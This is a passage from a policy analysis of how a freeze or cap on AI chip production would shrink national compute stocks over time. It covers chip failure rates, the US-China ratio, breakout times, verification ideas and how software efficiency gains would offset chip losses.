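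An agreement could also require owners to hand over failed modules for destruction, which would stop them from harvesting parts. Failed modules that could have been repaired would then be lost permanently. Hospitals and other users of AI services would lose capacity sooner, and inspectors would have to track individual modules.

Ending software support for old chips would be cheaper but less effective. Nvidia already does this routinely. In August 2025 it released a version of CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its GPUs, that no longer supported the V100's generation. Owners can keep using an older version, though they may miss security fixes. Restricting owners from lowering clock speeds or giving chips lighter work would achieve even less. Inspectors would have to monitor how every chip was running, and forcing chips to run hot would waste electricity.

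A compulsory retirement age would have a much larger effect, but only after a long delay. Because about 85 percent of the stock would be less than two years old when the freeze began, a six-year limit would remove at most 15 percent of it in the first four years. Owners would have to retire nearly all the rest in the following two years. They would also be scrapping chips that still worked, which a freeze with attrition is meant to avoid.

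### Where chips would still become obsolete

A production cap would allow some newer chips to be made, and where power is scarce, they could replace older ones that still work. Kshirsagar's argument applies here. If a data center can't get more electricity, running an old chip means giving up what a newer one could earn with the same power.

The size of this effect depends on rents. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200, a Blackwell chip, at 1,000, so one B200 uses as much power as 1.43 H100s. In early September, a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour and 1.43 H100s for $4.69. At 70 percent use, replacing the H100s with the B200 would have brought in about $12,700 more a year. At that rate, it would take about four years to recover the B200's estimated launch price of $50,000, quoted by DSHR's Blog. By late November, EconoTimes put the B200's rent at $9.52 an hour. Even with the H100 at $3.53,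 the higher of October's two prices, the B200 would have paid for itself in less than two years. Replacing working H100s can therefore make sense at some recent prices, if the data center has no other room for new chips and its power and cooling systems can handle them.

A low cap would limit how many old chips new ones could displace. Suppose a country has 1,000 H100s, no spare electricity and a cap of 50 new B200s a year. The new chips could displace at most about 71 H100s a year, or 7 percent of the original stock. Owners with spare power elsewhere might buy some of the displaced H100s and keep them in use. Kshirsagar doubts there are many such buyers, because anyone who buys a used H100 also needs a data center to run it in.

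If the United States alone stopped adding chips, customers of American chip owners could still rent newer chips in other countries. This competition would hold down the rents American owners could charge, giving them less reason to keep old chips running.

Even under a worldwide freeze, owners might at first retire some A100s and other old models to make room for newer chips that had been made but were not yet running. These would include chips in unsold servers and chips waiting for a data center with enough power. Such replacements would end once this backlog was gone.

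## How fast a frozen stock would shrink

Failure records support annual loss rates of 2 to 9 percent. At those rates, a frozen stock of AI chips would still have 62 to 90 percent of its computing power after five years. The stock would shrink faster if chips wore out at a certain age, but even then it would shrink little in the first three years, because most of the chips would be nearly new when the freeze began. Over a few years, a freeze would limit computing power far more by preventing growth than by letting chips wear out.

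### The stock as a sum of cohorts

A cohort is all the chips made in the same year. To find how much computing power remains some time after a freeze, take what each cohort had when new, multiply it by the share of chips that survive to the cohort's present age, and add up the results:

stock after t years = sum over all cohorts of (computing power made × share surviving to age a + t)

Here a is the cohort's age on the day of the freeze. The calculation needs the size of each cohort and a survival curve, which gives the share of chips still working at each age.

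The sizes are fairly well known. For a freeze at the end of 2026, they would be roughly as follows:

| Year made | Million H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 2% |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 9% |
| 2025 | 15 | 26% |
| 2026 | 35 | 62% |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. The 2025 figure is the 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 minus the figures for earlier years, and the 2026 figure assumes that the stock grows 2.6-fold this year. The table leaves out chips made before 2022, but they matter little because sales since 2022 should cover a very large majority of existing Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

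The survival curve is much less certain, and the answer depends heavily on it.

### If chips fail at a constant rate

Suppose that every chip has the same chance of failing each year, whatever its age. The ages of the cohorts then make no difference, and the sum reduces to one term, in which d is the annual loss rate:

stock after t years = stock at the freeze × (1 − d)^t

If a fraction d of the remaining chips wears out each year, half the stock is gone after ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − d) years, and only a tenth is left after ln 0.1 ÷ ln(1 − d) years.

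| Annual loss rate | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time to lose half | Time to a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 34 years | 114 years |
| 3.65% | 83% | 69% | 19 years | 62 years |
| 4% | 82% | 66% | 17 years | 56 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 7 years | 24 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3 years | 10 years |

The low, middle and high estimates for permanent physical failure are 2, 4 and 9 percent a year. At 3.65 percent a year, a fifth of the chips would be lost in six years, which is the most that the university cluster described on Hacker News could have lost. Titan's GPUs failed at about 20 percent a year when its resistor defect was at its worst, but no record suggests that a whole country's chips would keep failing at that rate for a decade.

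At the middle loss rate, the chip stock would take more than half a century to shrink tenfold. That reduction would make a rough estimate of breakout time ten times longer, from two weeks to about five months.

### If every chip lasts exactly five years

Many people who talk about AI chips lasting "five years" picture something different, in which a chip works until a certain age and then stops. For a fixed life of L years, and yearly output that had been growing by a factor of g before the freeze, the share left after t years is:

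(1 − g^−(L − t)) ÷ (1 − g^−L), until t reaches L

Suppose a country's chip output had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent world rate according to Epoch AI. In the five years before a freeze, the country made 16, 40, 100, 250 and finally 625 units of computing power. Its stock on the day of the freeze is the total, 1,031 units. With a five-year life, the oldest remaining cohort drops out each year:

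| Years after the freeze | Units lost that year | Units left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,015 | 98% |
| 2 | 40 | 975 | 95% |
| 3 | 100 | 875 | 85% |
| 4 | 250 | 625 | 61% |
| 5 | 625 | 0 | 0% |

Annual losses repeat the growth in production from five years earlier, so each year's loss is 2.5 times the previous year's. In the first year of the freeze, only the small output from five years earlier wears out. In the fifth year, all the chips made in the last year before the freeze wear out at once, removing three fifths of the original stock.

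The estimated cohorts for 2022 to 2026 give nearly the same result. More than 99 percent of the stock would remain after one year, 97 percent after two, 88 percent after three, 62 percent after four, and none after five.

How the stock shrinks depends on how fast production was growing before the freeze. If output had been level, a fifth of the stock would disappear every year. The fastest growth rate in the next table is Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2022, which includes the surge of 2023.

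| Yearly growth in output before the freeze | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| 1.5-fold | 92% | 81% | 64% | 38% | 0% |
| 2.5-fold | 98% | 95% | 85% | 61% | 0% |
| 3.3-fold | 99% | 97% | 91% | 70% | 0% |

Changing the chips' lifetime changes when the stock drops, but not the shape of the drop. With 2.5-fold growth and a six-year life, 84 percent of the stock would remain after four years and 60 percent after five. With a three-year life, 64 percent would remain after two years and none after three.

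If chip lifetimes were fixed, a three-year agreement would expire before many chips had worn out. A longer agreement would lead to a sudden shortage. Governments would have little time to move hospitals and other users onto fewer chips, and they might well restart production instead. In practice the drop would be less abrupt, because chips don't all fail at the same age and owners would have a strong incentive to keep the remaining ones running.

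### If chips wear out gradually

In a more realistic survival curve, few chips fail early, more fail as they approach a typical lifespan, and some last well beyond it. To estimate how much computing power Nvidia's chips provide, Epoch AI assumed that lifespans follow a bell curve with an average of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years, so about two thirds of chips fail between the ages of 3.5 and 6.5. Epoch AI also tried averages of three and nine years.

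The table below applies these curves to a stock whose yearly output had grown 2.5-fold. The last row adds a steady loss of 4 percent a year to the nine-year curve, since some chips would fail for reasons unrelated to age.

| Survival assumption | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 4% loss | 96% | 92% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
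| Constant 9% loss | 91% | 83% | 75% | 69% | 62% | 52% | 39% |
| Exactly 5 years | 98% | 95% | 85% | 61% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bell curve, average 3 years | 83% | 59% | 33% | 14% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Bell curve, average 5 years | 96% | 88% | 73% | 51% | 29% | 4% | 0% |
| Bell curve, average 9 years | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% | 94% | 71% | 12% |
| 4% loss and 9-year bell curve | 96% | 92% | 88% | 83% | 77% | 54% | 8% |

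If chips last five years on average, the stock halves in about four years, and the decline is spread over several years instead of coming mostly in one. Chips probably last longer than that. Epoch AI chose five years as roughly the midpoint between two records of average time between failures, 2.9 years per GPU on Titan and about nine years in Meta's Llama 3 training run. It noted that many of those failures may not have been permanent, so both figures are lower bounds on a chip's life. A five-year average would also mean that only a quarter of chips reach the age of six, but by Goedecke's reading, over 60 percent did even in the worst positions of Titan's coolest cage.

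Changing the assumed average lifespan from three years to nine raised Epoch AI's estimate of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips at the start of 2025 only from 3 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ operations per second, because rapid sales growth kept the stock young under either assumption. In a freeze, lifespan would become the main uncertainty, as the same change would raise the share left after five years from 4 percent to 94 percent.

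The combined curve in the last row is an illustration, since nobody has observed a large fleet of modern AI chips for nine years. For the first four years it is almost indistinguishable from a constant 4 percent annual loss, but after ten years it leaves 8 percent of the stock instead of 66 percent. Early in a freeze, observers could not tell from failure records which path the stock was on unless older chips had already begun to fail faster.

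Actual failures may not follow a smooth curve either. Min and colleagues found that fatal memory errors in Titan's GPUs peaked twice, and thought the early and late errors might have different causes. They excluded GPUs installed from 2016 onward, because few of these had failed and those that did failed through different mechanisms. Oak Ridge National Laboratory also had to rework Titan's GPUs three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly. Titan's survival curve partly reflects these particular problems, so it can't simply be applied to H100s or their successors.

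A young stock would be especially vulnerable to a similar defect because so much of it would come from one or two years of production. If a defect destroyed a fifth of the chips made in 2026, the whole stock would shrink by about 12 percent, the equivalent of three years of ordinary losses at the middle rate.

### Chips already in the pipeline

The working stock would keep growing for a while after a freeze began, because chips take time to get from the factory to a running data center. Epoch AI assumed a three-month delay between a chip's sale and its first use, and called this a loose estimate. Installing the chips sold in the three months before the freeze would increase the number of chips in operation by about a quarter.

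Epoch AI's sales database counts chips once they are delivered, so the projected 57 million H100-equivalents already include those waiting for installation. They exclude chips that factories have started but not finished, which an agreement might allow manufacturers to complete. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, factories are producing chips at a yearly rate of about 92 percent of the current stock (the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92). Completing one month of unfinished production would therefore add 8 percent to the stock, three months 23 percent and six months 46 percent.

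Three months' worth of additional chips would raise the total from 57 million H100-equivalents to about 70 million. If 9 percent of the stock were lost each year, it would take a little over two years to return to its level on the day of the freeze. It would take five years at a 4 percent loss rate and ten years at 2 percent. If every chip instead lasted exactly five years after installation, the stock would still be 8 percent above its starting level three years into the freeze.

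The definition of "production" could affect the size of the remaining stock more than several years of attrition. A ban only on processing new silicon wafers would allow factories to finish everything already on the production line. Stopping work at every stage would prevent this but would leave manufacturers with large quantities of half-made chips.

### The growth that a freeze would prevent

If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about 98 times as large after five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 97.7). A freeze with a 4 percent annual loss rate would instead leave 0.82 times the original stock, so the country would have about 1/120 of the computing power it would otherwise have had. Nearly all of that difference comes from halting production, because attrition reduces the stock by a factor of only 1.2 over the five years, or 1.6 at the high loss rate of 9 percent.

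Growth might not continue at that pace. Epoch AI found signs that it was slowing further, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Electricity could also limit growth. A 98-fold increase from 57 million H100-equivalents would give 5.6 billion. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 410 watts per H100-equivalent, and a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At that efficiency, the full stock would need about 4.6 terawatts, more than the world's power stations now generate on average. Reaching that stock in five years would take much more efficient chips and an enormous construction program.

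The halt would still matter more than attrition if growth were far slower. Suppose chip makers would otherwise have kept output constant at its level on the day of the freeze. After five years, with losses of 4 percent a year, the stock would have grown to about five times its original size. Stopping production would therefore reduce the stock at that point by a factor of about six, compared with a factor of 1.2 for attrition.

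| What happens over five years | Stock at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 98 times |
| Output stays level, 4% annual loss | 5 times |
| Freeze, 4% annual loss | 0.82 times |
| Freeze, 9% annual loss | 0.62 times |

The starting date therefore matters a great deal. If the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, it grows about 8 percent during each month of negotiation, and attrition at 4 percent a year would take nearly two years to remove that much. If the freeze were delayed by a year, attrition would take 22 years at that rate, or almost ten at 9 percent a year, to bring the stock back to its level at the start of the delay.

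### What a yearly cap would leave

Under a yearly cap, the stock moves toward q ÷ d, where q is the quota of new chips and d the annual loss rate. The gap between the current stock and that level shrinks by the fraction d each year:

stock after t years = q/d + (stock at the start − q/d) × (1 − d)^t

If the stock were 57 million H100-equivalents on the day the cap begins, a quota of 3 percent of that stock would allow 1.7 million a year. That is about 5 percent of estimated production in 2026 and less than Broadcom alone shipped in the third quarter of that year.

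| Annual loss rate | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 105% | 109% | 117% | 150% |
| 4% | 95% | 92% | 86% | 75% |
| 9% | 75% | 59% | 43% | 33% |

At a 9 percent loss rate, the stock would eventually settle at a third of its original size, but it would still be above 40 percent after two decades. At 2 percent, the same quota would eventually make the stock grow by half. Negotiators who set the quota before they knew the loss rate could therefore sign an agreement meant to shrink the stock that instead let it grow.

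They could avoid this by setting the quota as a fraction of the previous year's losses. If owners could replace one chip for every three that failed, the stock would shrink at two thirds of the loss rate, whatever that rate was. The stock would never level off, but inspectors would have to confirm that chips reported as failed had really failed.

Under any survival curve, the stock eventually settles at the yearly quota multiplied by the average life of a chip. A constant 9 percent loss rate implies an average life of about 11 years, so a yearly quota of 3 percent of the original stock again gives a long-run level of about one third. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the stock would fall to 15 percent of its original size after five years and stay there.

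The quota in these calculations is measured in computing power. If it were measured in number of chips, it would allow more computing power as chips improved. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's A100, which began shipping in 2020, as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, and the B300, which began shipping in 2025, as about 2.5. If chips kept improving at that rate, about eightfold every five years, a fixed number of new chips would add about 50 percent more computing power each year than the year before. Total computing power would eventually start growing again, even while the number of chips was falling.

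## How the gap between a leader and a rival would change

If a leading state and its rival both stopped adding AI chips and lost the same percentage each year, the ratio between their stocks would stay the same even as both shrank. If only the leader stopped adding chips, the rival would eventually draw level, but at likely loss rates this would take decades unless the rival could greatly expand its own stock.

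### Ratio and difference

If a leader has 100 units of computing power and a rival has 10, and both lose 9 percent a year, then after ten years the leader has 39 units and the rival has 3.9. The ratio is still ten to one, but the difference has fallen from 90 units to 35.

The ratio matters most in a race. If the agreement collapses and both sides start the same training run, the leader finishes in a tenth of the time. Its lead in days grows as the stocks shrink, because both runs take longer. In the earlier breakout example, the leader needed 13 days and the rival 91. After losing 9 percent of their chips a year for ten years, they would need 33 and 234 days if they diverted the same fractions of their stocks as before. The leader would then finish about 200 days ahead, up from 78.

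To catch up, the rival would have to make, buy or smuggle computing power equal to the difference between its own and the leader's. As that difference shrinks, a secret chip factory of a given size closes a larger share of it.

Whether other states could stop a violator in time depends on the violator's own stock of chips, not on either figure. In the same example, it would take about 9 years for the leader's breakout time to reach one month at a 9 percent loss rate, or 21 years at 4 percent.

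### Freezing only the leader

When only the leader is frozen, its stock declines by the annual loss rate d while the rival's holds steady or grows to an agreed limit. The time until they are equal is:

time to parity = ln(r ÷ m) ÷ −ln(1 − d)

Here r is the leader's starting stock divided by the rival's, and m is the multiple of its starting stock that the rival may reach. If the rival may only replace its losses, m is 1. For a leader that starts with ten times as much as its rival, the formula gives:

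| Leader's annual loss rate | Rival only replaces losses | Rival may triple its stock |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 114 years | 60 years |
| 4% | 56 years | 29 years |
| 9% | 24 years | 13 years |
| 20% | 10 years | 5 years |

The right-hand column assumes that the rival finishes tripling its stock before the leader's falls to the same level. In the 20 percent row, the rival's stock would have to grow about 23 percent a year. The loss rate affects the wait more than the starting ratio does. At a 9 percent loss rate, halving the ratio to five to one only shortens the wait from 24 years to 17.

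Ten to one is a reasonable approximation of the ratio of US to Chinese AI computing power. If the national shares since 2022 apply to the 57 million H100-equivalents expected at the end of 2026, the United States will have about 41 million and China 5.7 million, a ratio of seven to one. If China's share is instead the roughly 5 percent that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, the ratio would be about 14 to one.

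### Whether China could fill its quota

Most analysts doubt that China can catch up in AI chips. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei would produce only 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Newer figures from Epoch AI put Huawei's 2026 production at about 1.5 million chips, halfway between McGuire's middle and aggressive scenarios. Those chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, about 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

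These comparisons assume that Nvidia keeps supplying the United States. If it stopped, American chip losses and Huawei's output would both narrow the gap. At a 4 percent loss rate, the United States would lose about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in the first year, nearly twice what Huawei makes.

China would need about 230,000 H100-equivalents a year to replace its losses at a 4 percent loss rate, and 510,000 at 9 percent. Huawei's present output exceeds both, but much of it depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies stockpiled before export controls or have smuggled in since. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of this year's chips will use Chinese HBM, while another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese firms can make. Each of these chips has about half the computing power of an H100, so the two groups together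 provide roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents.

Even that may be optimistic. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, described a shortage of production capacity, and Huawei had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60 percent, citing scarce components.

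A second limit is the manufacturing technology of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Without EUV machines, SMIC will probably be unable to go beyond 5-to-7-nanometer-class processes this decade, according to Epoch AI. Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon into each chip, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. At a defect rate that leaves 70 percent of small smartphone processors usable, only 12 percent of pieces the size of a large AI processor would work.

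Tripling China's stock would therefore be much harder than maintaining it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce around 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese-made HBM. At that pace, with 4 percent of the stock lost each year, growing from 5.7 million to 17.1 million would take about 22 years. With 9 percent lost each year, the stock would never reach 17.1 million, because losses would equal production at about 11 million. But in an optimistic scenario for memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, enough to triple the stock in about a year.

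If China could add chips without a limit, the difference between the two stocks would shrink each year by the loss rate and also by China's new production:

time to parity = ln(1 + d × G ÷ P) ÷ −ln(1 − d)

G is the starting difference, about 35 million H100-equivalents, and P is China's yearly production, which the table holds constant.

| China's yearly production, in H100-equivalents | 2% loss rate | 4% | 9% |
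|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million (2026 output with Chinese memory) | 44 years | 33 years | 21 years |
| 1 million (expected by 2028 with Chinese HBM) | 26 years | 22 years | 15 years |
| 5 million (for illustration) | 7 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| 15 million (optimistic scenario for 2030) | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

China's production affects the gap much more than the American loss rate does. The figures cover only Huawei, but including other Chinese designers would not change them much. Those designers shipped about half of the 1.65 million Chinese AI cards sold in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, but most of their chips are weaker than Huawei's, and they compete with Huawei for the same memory.

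Imports could fill the quota far sooner. The 11.4 million H100-equivalents that China would need to triple its stock are about half of what Nvidia makes in a year. In December 2025 the American government announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has faster memory. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make in a year until at least 2028. But the think tank IFP counted only about 250,000 H200s made for China. While export controls remain, the United States would largely decide how fast China could fill its quota, so a Chinese negotiator would probably want guaranteed deliveries too.

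### What could tilt the result

The two stocks would probably shrink at different rates, because China's includes a larger share of old chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had 1.8 million H100-equivalents on its territory: 904,000 from Chinese makers, 460,000 from legal imports and 452,000 from smuggling. About 12 percent of this total was Nvidia and AMD chips from before the United States tightened its export controls in October 2023.

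If chips wear out, a difference in age between the leader's chips and the rival's would change the gap. If every chip lasted exactly five years, and production had been growing 2.5-fold a year for the leader and 1.5-fold a year for the rival, a four-year freeze on both would widen the leader's advantage from 10:1 to 16:1.

Different failure rates could have a similar effect. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it's unclear how well other engineers could repair them. If the rival lost 9 percent of its chips a year and the leader lost 4 percent, a ten-to-one lead would grow to 17 to one after a decade. These rates are hypothetical, since none of the main failure records cover Huawei's chips.

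Comparisons in H100-equivalents also tend to overstate the performance of Chinese chips. ChinaTalk counted Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77 of an H100 based on its specifications, but McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who found that it delivered 60 percent of an H100's performance. Software is part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, and had to return to Nvidia's.

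Comparing chips by arithmetic speed can understate a rival's capacity to run finished models, because this work depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of an H200's arithmetic speed, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at answering users' requests. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028 to reach 3.2 percent of Nvidia's when measured by memory speed, compared with 1 percent when measured by arithmetic speed.

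The ratio also changes if it is measured by electricity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, using Epoch AI's ownership database, puts China's share at about 11 percent in gigawatts, roughly twice its share of computing power, because China's chips do less work per watt. A treaty that limited power consumption, which is easier to observe than computation, would therefore make the two countries look more equal than they are in computing power.

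Many chips are also owned in one country, located in another and used from a third. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). Counting them toward China's total reduces the American advantage at the end of 2025 from about nine to one to less than six to one. The largest uncertainty in the rental estimate is a cluster in Malaysia involving China's ByteDance and America's Oracle.

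Ownership can be hard to establish. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reports that the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia may have owners with ties to China. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* warns of a related problem with the data centers the United States supports in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

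Breakout capacity depends mainly on who could keep using the chips after an agreement collapsed. An owner could cut off a tenant's access, and a host government could seize the owner's chips. A cautious agreement might therefore count chips hosted abroad against both the owner's state and the host state, and count rented chips against the tenant's state as well.

### The leader's objection

A leader would give up growth immediately, while the main security benefit, a longer breakout time on both sides, would take years to arrive. If the agreement then failed, the leader would face a stronger rival than before.

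Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this last concern about a different proposal. In *AI 2040*, a scenario AI Futures Project created and recommends, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They pause software progress but keep building chips, and by 2040 the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power in use and China 20 percent. Forethought worries that China would be much better placed to win a race if the deal broke down. It doesn't consider this a decisive objection, but would like to see versions of the plan that preserve more of the present balance between the two countries.

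A freeze on both countries would keep the ratio between their chip stocks roughly constant. Even a freeze on the leader alone would erode its advantage slowly, which protects the leader but makes a freeze unattractive to the rival. With a 4 percent annual loss rate and a rival that only replaced its losses, a ratio of ten to one would still be about eight to one after five years.

The leader would also benefit at once if the agreement capped the rival's stock, and a freeze would be relatively easy to reverse. Forethought argues for pausing hardware first because governments can add chips later if necessary, whereas people will resist destroying valuable data centers they have already built. The case for the leader accepting a freeze is weaker if the rival's stock is not capped, because a Chinese breakthrough in memory production could bring parity within a few years, as the table shows. The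 leader would want its own freeze to end automatically at an agreed ratio between the two stocks.

### The rival's objection

The rival's problem is that the gap would close slowly and could reopen quickly. After ten years at a 4 percent loss rate, the United States would have lost about 14 million H100-equivalents. Once Nvidia's factories were running again, they could replace those chips in about seven months at their 2026 pace. Throughout the ten years, the rival would have faced a leader that could break out within weeks.

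The best reply is that the gap would grow without a freeze. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Huawei about 1 million. A freeze would prevent most of that growth from the first year, even if China never reached parity. China would also keep its factories and its right to leave the agreement.

This addresses the complaint about fairness better than the one about safety. A rival that fears a secret American training run next year gains little from knowing that the American chip stock would otherwise have been larger. It would need intrusive inspections for as long as the leader's breakout time remained shorter than the detection time. In the example, that period was 21 years at a 4 percent loss rate.

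### Combining attrition with an early step

An early step, such as letting the rival buy chips, could shorten that dangerous period, and attrition would continue afterward. If China received three million H200s at the start, the ratio would drop from 7.2 to 4.7. Attrition at a 4 percent loss rate would take about ten years to produce the same drop. But the extra chips would also shorten China's breakout time by about a third, without lengthening the American one.

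Moving some of the leader's chips out of its sole control would address breakout more directly. If the United States placed 60 percent of its chips where it could not secretly divert them, its breakout time in the example would immediately rise from 13 days to 32. It would then fully control about three times as many chips as its rival. The relocated chips could still serve hospitals and businesses.

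*AI 2040* contains a far-reaching version of this idea. As Forethought describes it, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and the chips there need regular encrypted permission from China to keep running. China's data centers go to Canada on the same terms. Either side can then disable or destroy the other's computing power if it detects a violation.

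Forethought doubts that this would work reliably. Detection might take days, the violator might defend its data centers or disable the shutdown mechanism, and the other government might hesitate to act because it would expect to lose its own data centers in return. A freeze would ease some of these problems. In *AI 2040*, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so a violator could move extremely fast, and destroying the data centers would cause an enormous loss. Under a freeze, a violator would move far more slowly and the loss would be far smaller.

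Attrition would also make the relocation harder to undo. If the United States seized back all its relocated chips after ten years of 4 percent annual losses, it would have about 27 million H100-equivalents instead of the original 41 million. The relocation would protect the rival most in the first years, when the leader's stock was largest, and the rival would depend on that protection less as the chips wore out.

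## How software progress offsets a shrinking stock

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same AI capability with less computing, but the breakout times calculated so far assume that the computing needed for a forbidden system stays fixed. Most estimates find that it falls about threefold a year, and a fall of only 10 percent a year would offset a 9 percent loss of chips. A freeze would slow this research, because experiments need chips, but breakout times would probably still get shorter for years.

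### Effective compute

Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Forecasters use it to measure hardware and software progress on one scale, as in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). If a new training method gets the same result from half as many operations, every developer who adopts it has twice the effective compute without buying a chip.

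During a freeze, effective compute changes each year by this factor:

(1 − d) × s

If a country loses a fraction d of its chips each year and software efficiency grows by a factor of s, the two effects cancel when s equals 1 ÷ (1 − d). A software gain of about 10 percent a year offsets a 9 percent loss (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00), and a gain of about 4 percent offsets a 4 percent loss. Attrition would cancel a threefold annual software gain only if the country lost two thirds of its chips every year.

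### How fast software improves

Researchers usually measure software progress by comparing how much computing models from different years needed to reach the same score. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold. The third estimate, threefold, comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which started from the falling price of running models and removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

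Some estimates are much higher. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the yearly saving in computing could be tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked at the least computing that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels, and found a weighted average saving of 60-fold a year and a median of 16-fold. These figures measure how fast the computing needed to match an already achieved level falls. They may not apply to a system that nobody has built yet, and preventing such a system would be the main purpose of an agreement.

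The lowest figure comes from small experiments. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations per model. Better data reduced the computing needed 12-fold over the period, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year.

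Experiments this small probably miss much of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. A hidden project with few chips would therefore gain less from new software than a leading company would.

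### What software does to breakout time

Suppose a forbidden system takes a training run of 10²⁷ operations. A violator has a million H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and uses them at 40 percent of that speed:

10²⁷ ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The next table gives the length of the same run five years into a freeze, when the violator has fewer chips and better software.

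| Yearly software gain | 2% loss rate | 4% | 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 days | 35 days | 46 days |
| 10 percent | 20 days | 22 days | 29 days |
| 1.9-fold | 1.3 days | 1.4 days | 1.9 days |
| Threefold | 3 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |

Losing 9 percent of the chips each year adds 17 days to the run if software doesn't improve. If software efficiency triples every year, the run takes about five hours, and the loss rate hardly matters.

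No developer could build such a system in five hours, because parts of training have to happen in sequence and the preparation takes weeks. A violator would more likely use the gain to train with fewer chips. After five years of threefold annual gains, about 4,100 H100s could finish the run in the original 29 days. After ten years, 16 H100s could do it in about a month, and the MIRI draft treaty would leave clusters of that size unmonitored. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that governing AI through computing power would probably be infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

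### Why a freeze would slow research

The threefold rate comes from years when researchers had rapidly growing numbers of chips. Researchers test new methods by training models on those chips, and many methods show a clear benefit only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that the computing used for notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period, so growth in computing may explain much of what looks like steady progress in ideas.

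The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, gives the best-known estimate of what would happen if that growth stopped. In early 2026, one of its developers ran it with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of *AI 2040*. The first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up.

| When growth in computing power stops | Automated coder arrives | Time from there to superintelligence |
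|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | More than 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

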